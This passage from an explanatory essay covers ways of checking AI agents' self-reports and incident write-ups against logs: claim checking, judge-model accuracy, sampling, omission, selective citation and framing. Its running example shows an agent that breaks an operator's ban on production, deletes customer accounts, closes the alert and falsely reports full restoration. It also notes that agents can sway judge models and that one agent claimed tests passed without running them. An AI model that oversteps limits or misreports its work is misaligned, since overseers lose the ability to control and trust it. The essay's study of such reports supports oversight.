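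The system checks whether the cited tool result exists, whether the evidence really comes from it, and whether the stated relation holds. Each check scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the system multiplies the scores:

validity = result exists × evidence is genuine × relation holds

One failure makes the whole record invalid. In the final stage of training, one invalid record also reduced the model's reward for the entire answer to zero, even if the answer was correct. That stage raised the model's traceability score from 78% to 94%.

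To build their training data, Yu and colleagues also removed each piece of cited evidence and ran the task again. If the answer and its source records stayed the same, they discarded the example, since the cited evidence might have been redundant or might never have supported the answer. An investigator could similarly delete a log line cited in an AI-written report and ask the model to write the report again. If the claim still appears, the model may have taken it from another line or made it up.

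The experiments used questions about images, and the answers averaged 2.4 sentences. A long postmortem has many more claims, and more of them depend on several log entries at once, so the 94% probably wouldn't apply.

### DeepFaith

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, apply claim checking directly to incident reports. Their system writes up long, multi-stage attacks on company networks. Other models first analyze the network's logs, estimate which stage the attack has reached, pick out the important events and choose a defensive action. DeepFaith then works in four steps:

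1. It converts the other models' output into labeled text fields.
2. It puts those fields into a prompt that tells the language model to avoid unsupported claims.
3. The language model, LLaMA-2-13B, writes a summary, a timeline and a reason for the chosen action.
4. A checker splits the report into claims and calculates the share that match the evidence. If the share is below 0.8, the model writes the report again.

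The researchers staged attacks on a test network and compared DeepFaith with three alternatives: the same language model without the labeled fields or the instructions about evidence, that model with a prompt to reason step by step before writing, and fixed templates that a program filled in. The error analysis covered 200 reports.

| Method | Invented events | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|
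| Language model alone | 21.4% | 32% |
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning | 15.8% | 25% |
| Fixed templates | 5.2% | 28% |
| DeepFaith | 6.1% | 8% |

DeepFaith greatly reduced invented events, though the templates had slightly fewer. A template leaves a program little room to invent anything, but it also has no place for facts its designer didn't anticipate. The templates had a 22.5% rate of missing critical evidence, and DeepFaith conveyed more of the available evidence than any of the alternatives. A sensible compromise for a real incident report might be to use a template for facts that must always appear, such as times, counts and affected systems, and let a model write the rest.

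The templates' figures show that the table's two columns measure different things. The paper doesn't explain how the error rates were normalized, so the 6.1% shouldn't be read as the share of DeepFaith's claims that were false.

A report can also pass with unsupported claims. In the paper's worked example, a report passes with a score of 0.83, with about one claim in six unsupported. Like claim precision, the score weights all claims equally, so the unsupported one could be the most important. For a report that people will act on, it would be safer to correct or remove each failed claim than to accept a passing score.

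Phan and colleagues use the same score to reject reports and to evaluate the system, so some improvement was almost inevitable. But most of the improvement remained without the final check: the average score was 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the full system and 0.68 for the language model alone. DeepFaith also compares reports with the other models' conclusions, not with the raw log. If those models get the stage of an attack wrong, the report will repeat the mistake and still pass the check.

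### When the checker is wrong

A judge model can approve claims that the log doesn't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having a human coder check 99 claims it had already judged. The coder read the same logs without seeing the model's verdicts and decided whether any logged action supported each claim.

| | Judge model accepted | Judge model rejected | Total |
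|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepted | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human rejected | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model accepted 66 of the 99 claims, and the human accepted 36. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims the human rejected. The two agreed on 55 claims, or 56%, which is little better than the 45% or so expected if both had picked claims at random at these rates. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

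The model's rejections were more reliable than its approvals. The human agreed with 26 of its 33 rejections (79%) but only 29 of its 66 approvals (44%). A reviewer with limited time should therefore recheck the claims such a model has approved before those it has rejected.

One claim the human rejected was "All tests pass." The agent had searched the test files but never run the tests. A log like that contains many entries about tests, which a careless checker could easily mistake for support.

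These 99 claims were harder than average, because the researchers sent claims to the model only when simple rules couldn't settle them. They also drew the sample from across the model's verdict categories, so the sample's percentages don't describe all self-reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one may do better. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's overall rate of unsupported claims, which seems right given these results.

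In an earlier attempt at the validation, the human coder could choose "supported", "partial" or "unsupported", and chose "partial" for 77% of the judgments. A checker could overuse "unsettled" in the same way unless required to state what evidence is missing.

Sanayei and colleagues had much better results with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a stricter procedure. They took 637 pairs of agent runs and planted a fault in one member of each pair, such as a false claim or an action that silently failed. Sauron, which compared the log with the final state of the files and data, detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. A simpler judge that read only the agent's final response flagged clean runs more often (68%) than faulty ones (51%). With the full log, the same judge detected 84% of the faults and raised false alarms on 13% of the clean runs. Access to the log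 made the largest difference, but the judge still missed faults that Sauron detected.

Sauron also tended to err in the opposite direction from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test, it disagreed with human graders on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and in 48 of those cases it read the criterion more strictly than they did. Anyone who plans to rely on a judge model should therefore first compare its verdicts with human verdicts on their own reports, and check which way it errs as well as how often. Agents can also write text to sway a judge, and Sanayei and colleagues don't claim that Sauron can resist an agent trained to fool it.

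### How many claims to spot-check

A person who can't check every claim can check a random sample. Suppose a report makes N claims, k of them are false, and the reviewer checks n. The chance of catching at least one false claim is

1 − C(N−k, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only true claims. For a report with 40 claims, two of them false, and a sample of ten, it works out to (30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39), or about 56%. The reviewer therefore has a 44% chance of catching a false claim. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to check 31 of the 40 claims.

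| False claims among 40 | Chance of catching one with 10 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 38 |
| 2 | 44% | 31 |
| 4 | 70% | 21 |
| 8 | 92% | 12 |

Spot checks usually expose a report that is wrong throughout, but they can easily miss one or two serious errors. A report can pass ten checks and still contain a false claim about the most important event. It makes sense to check every claim that could change the decision and sample the rest.

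The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every false claim in the sample. A judge model that accepted false claims as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the validation would miss about 59% of them. If its errors were independent, ten checks would give it about a 20% chance of catching at least one of the two false claims, instead of 44%. Even if it checked all 40 claims, the chance would be about 66%.

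### Claims the report never makes

A check that starts from the report's claims can't reveal what the report omits. Suppose the agent in the ten-line log had written only that it removed 4,120 rows, restored 290 accounts and passed 12 of 14 tests. Lines 5, 7 and 8 support those claims, so the report would have perfect claim precision, and perfect citation scores too if it cited the right lines. The reviewer still wouldn't know that the rows came from the production database, that the operator had told the agent to leave that database alone, or that 22 customers had no accounts.

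## What a true report can leave out, and how to find it

The agent's final message in the ten-line log made six claims, and only one was false: that the agent had restored every affected account. Without that sentence, the message might read:

"An access problem arose, and the agent used another password. It removed records and restored 290 accounts. 12 of 14 tests passed."

The log supports all five remaining claims, so claim precision rises from 83% to 100%, although the reviewer has learned nothing new.

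### Coverage and materiality

An omission is a log entry that the report doesn't convey. Coverage is the share of entries that it does convey, and a checker can calculate it for the whole log or only for the material entries:

coverage = log entries conveyed ÷ all log entries

material coverage = material entries conveyed ÷ all material entries

The shortened message conveys at least part of lines 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, so its coverage is 5/10, or 50%. Its coverage of the six material entries is lower.

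| Material entry | In the shortened message? |
|---|---|
| Line 1: the operator rules out changes to production. | No |
| Line 4: the agent notes that the password is probably for production. | No |
| Line 5: the agent deletes 4,120 production rows. | Partly ("removed records") |
| Line 6: an alert warns that 312 of the rows are live accounts. | No |
| Line 7: the agent restores 290 of the 312 accounts. | Partly ("restored 290 accounts") |
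| Line 9: the agent closes the alert. | No |

Material coverage is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The message would score zero if the checker also required the detail that makes each entry material, such as the word "production" in line 5 or the total of 312 in line 7.

Most omissions are harmless, since a summary is meant to leave things out. To find the misleading ones, a checker can run the materiality test in reverse, by putting the missing entry back into the report and asking whether the verdict might change. Adding that the failed login was to the staging database would make little difference, but adding line 4 could change the verdict. The checker should apply this test to the report as a whole, because one sentence can convey several entries. For example, "The agent restored 290 of the 312 customer accounts it had deleted" covers both lines 6 and 7.

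Coverage has the opposite weakness to claim precision, because an author can get a perfect coverage score by pasting in the entire log. The two scores are most informative when read together, alongside the report's length.

Omissions are also common in practice. In the Google study of security incidents, analysts pointed them out almost as often as inaccuracies.

### How accurate citations can mislead

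Suppose the agent adds citations to the shortened message:

"An access problem arose (line 2), and the agent used another password (lines 3 and 5). It removed records (line 5) and restored 290 accounts (line 7). Twelve of 14 tests passed (line 8)."

Every citation supports its claim, so citation recall and precision are both 100%. No claim is false, so a spot check would find nothing wrong however many claims the reviewer sampled. Each successful check would probably make the reviewer trust the message more, although the reviewer would learn nothing about the lines that the message doesn't cite.

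This is selective citation, which means citing real log entries that favor one reading and leaving out those that count against it. The citation for the password covers lines 3 and 5 but skips the warning between them. A reviewer who opens the cited lines will see that the rows came from production (line 5) and that the total was 312 (line 7). But nothing in the message leads to the operator's instruction, the warning or the closed alert.

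Selective citation can also make an incident look worse. A report that cited lines 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 but left out line 7 would suggest that all 312 customers had permanently lost their accounts. Selective citation does not require bad intent, because a model that overlooks line 4 produces the same text as one that omits it deliberately.

### When silence gives the author away

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, that of a buyer who must judge a product when the seller presents only some of the facts. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product but can't misreport it. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing strategy alone, the buyer assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose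 everything that matters to the purchase.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the logic with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. Anyone judging a silent student would then expect an average of 2.9, the midpoint of the remaining range, so students between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to reveal theirs. Once they do, the expected grade of a silent student drops to 2.45, and students above that have a reason to reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until silence implies the lowest possible grade.

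This result depends on several premises, and incident reports don't fit any of them well. If it did hold for incident reports, reviewers wouldn't need to worry much about omissions. An agent would gain nothing by leaving out the warning in line 4, because the reviewer would assume the worst about any warning the agent didn't mention.

Milgrom assumes that the salesman can't lie. AI authors do make false claims, but checking each claim against the log can bring a report closer to meeting that assumption.

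Disclosure also has to carry no penalty. In a report, every added fact takes up the reader's time, and even a small penalty can lead the writer to leave facts out. Smith gives the equilibrium condition for costly disclosure. In the grades example, if revealing a grade carried a penalty equivalent to 0.1 grade points, students below 2.2 would stay silent. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the available pieces of data. The salesman then reports the k most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A reviewer who has time to read only five sentences is in much the same position as this buyer.

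A buyer who assumes the worst about whatever a salesman leaves out must know what the salesman wants, which is easy to guess in a shop. An agent's account of its own mistake, or a company's account of its own product, may well favor its author. A model that summarizes a stranger's phishing email has no obvious stake, so a reviewer who assumed the worst about every gap would often be wrong.

Finally, the buyer has to be able to detect withholding. Milgrom notes that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A reviewer who hasn't seen the log can't verify this. This is probably the most serious failure, because the reviewer can't hold a missing warning against the author without knowing whether there was one to report.

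### When the reader doesn't know what exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. One possible explanation is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that they have none. Investors then can't tell a manager with nothing to report from one with bad news, so silence no longer implies the worst.

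We can use Smith's formula to work out how much bad news this hides. Suppose some of the same students have no grade record and can't prove that they don't have one.

| Chance that a student has no record | Grade people infer from silence | Share of students with records who hide them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0% |
| 1% | 2.18 | 9% |
| 10% | 2.48 | 24% |
| 50% | 2.83 | 41% |

If there is even a 1% chance that a student has an innocent reason for showing no record, about one student in eleven can gain by hiding a low average. This hurts the honest students who have no record to show. Their expected average is 3.0, but when half of all students lack a record, people treat them as if it were 2.83.

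In the ten-line log, the agent wrote down a warning before it deleted the rows. In another run, it might not have thought of the warning, and a message that didn't mention one would be complete. A reviewer who sees only the message can't tell the two runs apart, and so gives an agent that ignored a warning some of the trust due to an agent that had no warning.

### Do readers discount selected evidence enough?

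Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, ran a laboratory experiment with 414 students. In each round, an urn was equally likely to be red or yellow and held balls labeled A to D. As made up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow one. A sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show one or three of them to a receiver, depending on the version of the experiment. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders couldn't fake a ball, so everything they showed was true.

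Receivers put the probability of red at 82% on average when the sender had only one ball and showed an A, and at 64% when the sender had picked the A from 50 balls. They were right to lower their estimates, but they should have lowered them further. If every sender showed an A whenever one was available, an A chosen from 50 balls would be almost no evidence for red, because 50 draws from the yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time. Some senders were reluctant to mislead and held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, so an A was still some evidence for red. Even allowing for that, receivers' estimates in this version were about ten percentage points too high.

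Senders who had no more balls than they could show revealed about two thirds of them. Senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from showed 95% to 100% of the number allowed, because they could nearly always find something favorable. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to show the full number would achieve little in such cases. Likewise, a rule that every incident report must cite at least five log entries would hardly constrain an author with thousands to choose from.

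The students guessing the color of an urn weren't professional reviewers, but they knew how many balls the sender had seen, and reviewers often don't know how much a report's writer saw. The students also learned the truth after every round, feedback that a reviewer who never opens the log doesn't get. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that without such repeated feedback, many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what senders had withheld.

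Partial disclosure may be especially hard to interpret. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavorable information, because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they disclosed only one. The receivers did not become more suspicious. Likewise, a report that discloses the failed tests but omits the closed alert might not make readers more suspicious.

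### A reader who can check only one thing

Sometimes the reviewer knows what the possible facts are but has time to check only one. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out the best rule for such a reviewer. In their first example, a listener wants to accept a speaker's request only if two scores add up to at least 1. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker knows both scores and wants the request accepted whatever they are.

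If the listener ignores the speaker, the best rule is to check one score and accept if it is at least 1/2. This gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the listener instead lets the speaker choose which score to show and accepts only if that score is at least 2/3, the error rate falls to a sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

If the speaker chose the evidence but the threshold stayed at 1/2, the listener would still be wrong a quarter of the time, because too many bad requests have one score that high. A reviewer should therefore set a higher bar for evidence the author chose than for evidence the reviewer chose. For example, if an agent reports its best test result, a pass should count for less than a pass on a test the reviewer chose.

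Random checks can also help, because the speaker can't prepare for them by making sure that one particular fact holds up. In another example, there are three yes-or-no facts, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the listener wants to accept if at least two facts are true. The speaker names two facts as true, and the listener checks one of them at random. The error rate is 3/16, or about 19%, compared with at least 25% for any rule that doesn't use chance.

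In both examples, the listener has a list of the relevant facts. But a reviewer who doesn't know the alert exists can't choose to check it.

### Why models leave things out

These theories treat omission as a strategy, but a model can also omit a fact because of where it appears in the input. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They divided each source into thirds and scored how close each third was in meaning to the summary. On average, the summaries were closest to the first third. In 4% to 8% of them, depending on the model and the type of text, the summary was closer to the first third than to the middle by enough to meet the threshold for bias the researchers had set in advance.

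The effect is modest, and some of it may be justified, because people often put the main point first. The models were GPT-3.5 and three small open ones, all long out of date. Still, this habit is a problem with logs, because software writes entries in chronological order, so the damage and the state of any repairs usually come late. In the ten-line log, three of the six material entries are in the second half, and they contain everything about the customers.

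Zhan and colleagues found a related pattern in six more recent research agents. They grouped the passages the agents had retrieved into clusters with similar content and checked which clusters the agents used. The agents favored material they found early, even when later material was more relevant. They were also more likely to leave out facts that few passages mentioned. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, the agents did not use 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones, and all six left out a larger share of the small clusters.

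The method may explain part of that gap, because a cluster counted as used if the agent drew on any of its passages, and a large cluster has more of them. But the finding is still a reason to look out for facts that a log records only once. An outage can trigger the same error message thousands of times, while a warning like the one in line 4 appears in a single entry.

### Summaries of summaries

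Losses compound when people summarize a summary. An agent's log may go into a technical report, which somebody condenses into a briefing, which somebody else reduces to a paragraph for the board. If each layer keeps a share r of the material facts it receives, the share left after n layers is rⁿ.

| Share each layer keeps | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
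| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |

If each layer kept 80% of the material entries it received, the board's paragraph would convey about three of the six in the ten-line log. If the losses were independent, the chance of all six surviving would be under 2%.

These figures are calculated, not measured, and real losses will be less regular. Later losses may be smaller if the facts that survive the first layer are the most prominent ones, which later writers are likely to keep, or larger because each layer is usually shorter than the one before. Either way, a writer who sees only the previous summary can't restore what it left out. Writing the board's paragraph directly from the log, with a 20% loss, would preserve 80% of the material facts instead of 51%. When working from the log isn't practical, writers can pass a list of the material entries from layer to layer and check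 each new version against it.

### Checks that start from the log

To find omissions, a checker has to start with the log and look for its contents in the report, which is the reverse of claim checking.

The most direct method is to list the material entries and search the report for each one, as in the table of six entries above. The checker should make the list before reading the report, because a fluent report can influence which entries seem important. For a long log, code can collect candidates such as deletions, alerts, refused logins and permission changes, and a person or a model can judge which are material. Code would easily find the deletion in line 5 but might miss the warning in line 4, which is an ordinary sentence in the agent's reasoning.

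A checker can also sample log entries at random, decide which are material, and check whether the report conveys those. The author can't predict which entries will be chosen. But material entries may be rare. Suppose a report on a log of 17,000 entries, about as long as the attacker's log at Hugging Face, omitted 20 material ones. A random sample of 100 entries would have only an 11% chance of including any of them, and the checker would need to read about 2,360 entries for a 95% chance. Sampling works much better if the log is filtered first. If code narrowed the log to 400 risky entries that included all 20, a sample of 50 would have about a 94% chance of including at least one.

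Planting known facts tests the model that writes the reports, not a particular report. An investigator adds invented events to a copy of an old log, asks the model for a report and counts how many of the events appear in it. The original log is evidence and should not be altered. The invented events should be realistic, because a model may give special attention to an entry that looks odd. Placing them at the beginning, middle and end would show whether position matters, and repeating some of them would show whether the model tends to omit facts that appear only once. The test needs a fairly large number of events to give a precise estimate. If the report includes 16 out of 20, the estimated rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

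Required fields can prevent some omissions before anyone has to look for them. For the ten-line log, a completed form might look like this:

| Required field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limits broken | The agent changed production after the operator had ruled that out (lines 1 and 5). |
| Warnings before the action | The agent wrote that the password was probably for production (line 4). |
| Harm found | The agent deleted 4,120 rows, including 312 live customer accounts (lines 5 and 6). |
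| Harm remaining | 22 accounts are still missing, and the log shows no restoration of the other 3,808 rows (line 7). |
| Alerts closed | The agent closed the only alert with 22 accounts missing (line 9). |

The form covers all six material entries in five short rows. If an author leaves "Warnings before the action" blank, the reader can see the omission, and if the author writes "none", a checker can test that claim against the log. This partly restores Milgrom's premise that the reader can detect withholding. A named field also fixes the topic the author must address, whereas a minimum number of citations leaves that choice to the author.

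A form, like the fixed templates in the DeepFaith experiments, can miss anything its designer didn't think of. It therefore needs room for other facts and works best alongside a check of the log.

### Who decides what is material?

All of these methods except random sampling of the whole log depend on somebody's judgment about what matters, and with random sampling the checker still has to judge each sampled entry. Critics could fairly argue that this only moves the problem, because a company that is not allowed to hide a fact in its report could instead leave it off the list of material entries. The report could then score 100% for coverage, which would make the omission look official.

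One reply is that an operator could set the criteria before an incident, when nobody knows which facts will be embarrassing. The operator could decide that any broken limit, earlier warning or unrepaired harm is material. This would have caught the worst omissions in the agent's message, but the operator would still have to interpret the criteria, for example by deciding whether an account counts as repaired if the agent restored it with a day's data missing.

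Having two people list the material entries separately also helps. Entries that only one of them lists are debatable, and the report can usually include each in a single sentence. This works less well if both people work for the company that caused the incident, so one of them should ideally represent the readers.

Different readers need different lists of material entries, so no short report can serve them all equally well. The 22 customers, for example, mainly want to know when they will get their accounts back. The author can at least state which decision the report is meant to support, publish the list of material entries with it and say how many log entries nobody read. Readers making a different decision can then see what to ask for.

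## How wording and order change the apparent blame and severity

A report can contain only supported claims, cover every material log entry, and still make an incident look better or worse than it was. It can do this through framing, the choice of wording, order and emphasis that changes how readers judge the same facts. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) cites the communication scholar Robert Entman, who describes framing as selecting parts of a situation and making them stand out in a text. The selection can favor a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it or who is to blame.

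### Equivalent wordings and selective emphasis

Equivalency framing means stating one fact in two equivalent ways. Line 8 of the ten-line log supports both "12 of 14 tests passed" and "2 of 14 tests failed", and a reader can work out either from the other.

Emphasis framing gives one fact more prominence than another. "The agent restored 290 customer accounts" and "22 customers still have no account" both follow from lines 6 and 7, but a reader can't infer either one from the other. A report that put the first in its headline and the second in an appendix would fully cover those lines and still favor the agent.

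*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) is the classic demonstration of equivalency framing. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first program was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. Other students read that 400 people would die under the same program, and only 22% of them chose it.

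Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment closer to an incident report, in which people set a higher fine for a company when told there was an 80% chance it knew its advertisement was deceptive than when told there was a 20% chance it didn't know. Effects like this are usually moderate. In one analysis of many studies on moral judgments, the average effect was half a standard deviation, or about a fifth of one after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

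### Six devices, shown on the ten-line log

| Device | Milder | Harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding or naming the actor | "4,120 production rows were deleted." | "The agent deleted 4,120 production rows." |
| Euphemism or loaded word | "The agent cleaned up 4,120 rows." | "The agent destroyed 4,120 rows." |
| Denominator | "The agent restored 93% of the customer accounts." | "The agent restored 7% of the deleted rows." |
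| Order | "The agent restored 290 accounts after deleting 312." | "The agent deleted 312 accounts and later restored 290." |
| Intent | "The agent strayed into production." | "The agent broke into production." |
| Justification | "The agent needed another password because the staging login had failed." | "The agent used the failed login as an excuse to try another password." |

The passive voice is the best-known way to hide an actor. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) gives the example "The forecast was revised", which leaves out the analysts who revised it. Software can find passive sentences by rule and calculate their share of a text, but active sentences can hide the actor too. For example, "A cleanup removed 4,120 rows" is active but doesn't mention the agent that ran the cleanup. Naming the agent isn't necessarily neutral either, since it can draw attention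 away from the company that deployed it or the person who left a live password in a configuration file.

The choice of verb can imply a claim without stating it. "Cleaned up" suggests that the rows were rubbish, although at least 312 of them weren't, and "destroyed" suggests that they couldn't be recovered. In a well-known experiment, people watched films of car accidents and then estimated the cars' speed. Their average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the question said the cars "smashed" into each other and 31.8 when it said they "contacted" each other. Flusberg and colleagues warn that later studies haven't consistently reproduced this result.

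Both percentages in the table are correct, because 290 is 93% of 312 accounts and 7% of 4,120 rows. The percentage for the remaining harm also depends on the total used. The 22 missing accounts are 7% of the affected accounts but 0.5% of the deleted rows, and if the company had a million customers, they would be 0.002% of those. The phrase "22 of the 312 affected accounts" gives the reader both the count and the total it is compared with.

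In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tried to make models' summaries of opinions fairer by telling the models to count first, for example how many of eight reviews were positive. Adding this instruction to a plain prompt improved one fairness score for GPT-4o-mini but worsened it for GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3 model. The instruction worked better alongside instructions to reason step by step. For an incident report, having code do the counting would be safer.

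Order matters because first impressions affect how people interpret what follows. Flusberg and colleagues cite a large study in which people who heard a person's good trait first endorsed about 7% more positive descriptions of that person. The effect persisted when participants believed a computer had shuffled the traits. Chronological order at least prevents the author from choosing what comes first. In the ten-line log, it helpfully puts the operator's instruction first, but it leaves the closed alert near the end, where a hurried reader may miss it.

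Verbs such as "strayed" and "broke into" imply something about intent that the log can't confirm or rule out. The choice of verb can also reflect what the writer believes. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched a video of someone causing damage and described it. Those who thought the person had meant to do it were more likely to describe the person as causing the damage, as in "she broke it".

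A report adopts its subject's justification when it presents the subject's reasons as facts. Writing "the agent needed another password" does this, because the agent could have stopped and asked the operator. If the agent's final message gives the failed login as the reason, a careful author would write "the agent said it needed another password". A model that has just read pages of an agent's reasoning may easily adopt the agent's point of view, which might help explain the charitable summaries that METR's investigators received from their analysis agents.

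Harsher wordings can mislead as badly as milder ones. One harsh version reads, "An AI agent broke into a live database, destroyed 4,120 records, wiped out 312 customer accounts and silenced the alarm." Each part is based on a log entry, but "wiped out" omits the fact that 290 accounts were restored, and "silenced the alarm" suggests a cover-up, when the log shows only that the agent closed an alert. A company that believed this version might shut down a useful system when it really needed to move a password.

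### What naming the actor does to blame and fines

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, measured how much a small change in grammar affects blame. In their first study, 236 Stanford students read about Mrs. Smith, who accidentally started a restaurant fire. One group read that she "flopped her napkin on the centerpiece candle", toppled the candle and ignited the tablecloth. The other group read that her napkin flopped on the candle, the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Both versions named Mrs. Smith and used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. The students rated how much she was to blame and decided how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay.

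In the second study, 179 students read the same story along with a blame score from an independent panel. In the third, 589 people answered questions online about the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, which ended with Janet Jackson's breast exposed on live television. In one version of the account, Justin Timberlake "unfastened a snap and tore part of the bodice", and in the other "a snap unfastened and part of the bodice tore".

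| Study | Judgment | Person as subject | Object as subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire | Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Restaurant fire | Payment | $935 | $689 |
| Restaurant fire with panel score | Payment | $731 | $578 |
| Super Bowl | Timberlake's share of the blame | 39% | 30% |
| Super Bowl | Timberlake's fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

Making the person the subject of the sentence raised the payments by 36% and 26% in the restaurant studies and the fine by 53% in the Super Bowl study. In the second study, the wording affected payments even though the students already had a panel's blame score. The score had a larger effect, with the average payment rising from $426 when the panel gave a 1 to $974 when it gave a 7.

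Some participants in the third study also watched a video of the incident, before or after reading about it. The effect of the wording was about the same with or without the video. If a reviewer reads a report before opening the log, the report's wording may therefore still affect how they judge the log.

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant studies and confirmed the results in English. In Croatian, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. The size of the effect may depend on the language of the report.

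These experiments didn't test the passive voice, although people often cite them as if they did. The passive "the tablecloth was ignited" implies that somebody ignited it, while "the tablecloth ignited" doesn't. *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame* (Zhou, Smith and Lee, 2021) examined the passive in over 22,000 real accounts of disputes. Writers whom readers blamed used first-person passives differently from writers they didn't blame. But writers who are at fault may describe events differently, so this doesn't show that the grammar changed anyone's verdict.

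Fausey and Boroditsky raise the same problem with their own figures from London's Old Bailey court, where 77% of cases with "burned it" in the record ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 57% of those with "it burned". The experiments are better evidence, but none involved judging an AI agent, whose operator or developer might get some of the blame.

### How often models change the framing

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC News articles. It counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through a recognizable interpretation, for example by assigning responsibility or using judgmental words. In one case, the journalist's summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model wrote that the country had been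 "hit by a growing scandal".

Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and an expert in linguistics labeled 320 of the summaries to check them. The expert labels agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" verdicts, and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had called unframed. The researchers used these figures to correct the totals:

estimated framing rate = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p)

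Here p is the share of summaries that the models labeled as framed. If p is 60%, the corrected estimate is about 53%. The same correction applies to every system, so it can't remove any tendency the models have to misjudge one system's style more than another's.

Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed a larger share of summaries than journalists did. Journalists framed about 53% of political summaries, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded that rate. In health and science, journalists framed 31%, and many of the larger models framed more. The study doesn't record whether the framing made events look better or worse. An incident report also gives an author far more room for framing than a single sentence does.

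Alessa and colleagues measured direction, using sentiment as a stand-in for framing. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a mismatch counted as a change. For product reviews, sentiment changed in 14.5% to 16% of summaries by three of the models and in 34.5% of those by the fourth, Phi-3-mini. For news interviews, it changed in 21.9% to 26.2% of summaries.

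Complete reversals of sentiment were rare, and summaries moved toward neutral more often than away from it. Between 9% and 13% of the interview summaries turned a negative source neutral, while 7% to 9% turned a neutral one negative. The shift from negative to neutral matters more for incident reports, because their source is usually bad news. But the models are long out of date, and sentiment is a crude measure that would probably miss the difference between "the agent deleted the rows" and "the rows were deleted".

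In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite about 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a short story from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a victim or an investigator. Two other models then checked the rewrites for changes in who was responsible, such as "the army burned the village" becoming "the village burned".

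Both judges found an unjustified change of this kind in 0.4% of the summaries and 6.4% of the stories. Of the changes that affected the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67% reduced the perpetrator's responsibility. In a story based on a report of an alleged rape, a conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", wording that leaves out the alleged attacker. Counting passive verbs would have missed this, since only 6.5% of verbs in the stories were passive, compared with 13.5% in the original articles.

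Checking claims didn't reliably catch these changes either. Of 1,445 stories about harmful events, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the article, but at least one judge found a change in responsibility in 34% of those 562. Both judges found one in only 27 (about 5%), so the estimate depends heavily on how strict the judge is.

These results are fairly reassuring about plain summaries. A postmortem probably falls between the two forms, because it has to explain how events led to one another but doesn't need a narrator with feelings. One fault, stating as fact something that the article had attributed to a person, was more common in the summaries. An incident report with this fault would present an agent's excuse as a finding. The judges allowed narrators some liberties that they didn't allow summaries, which may account for part of the gap.

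### Is any wording neutral?

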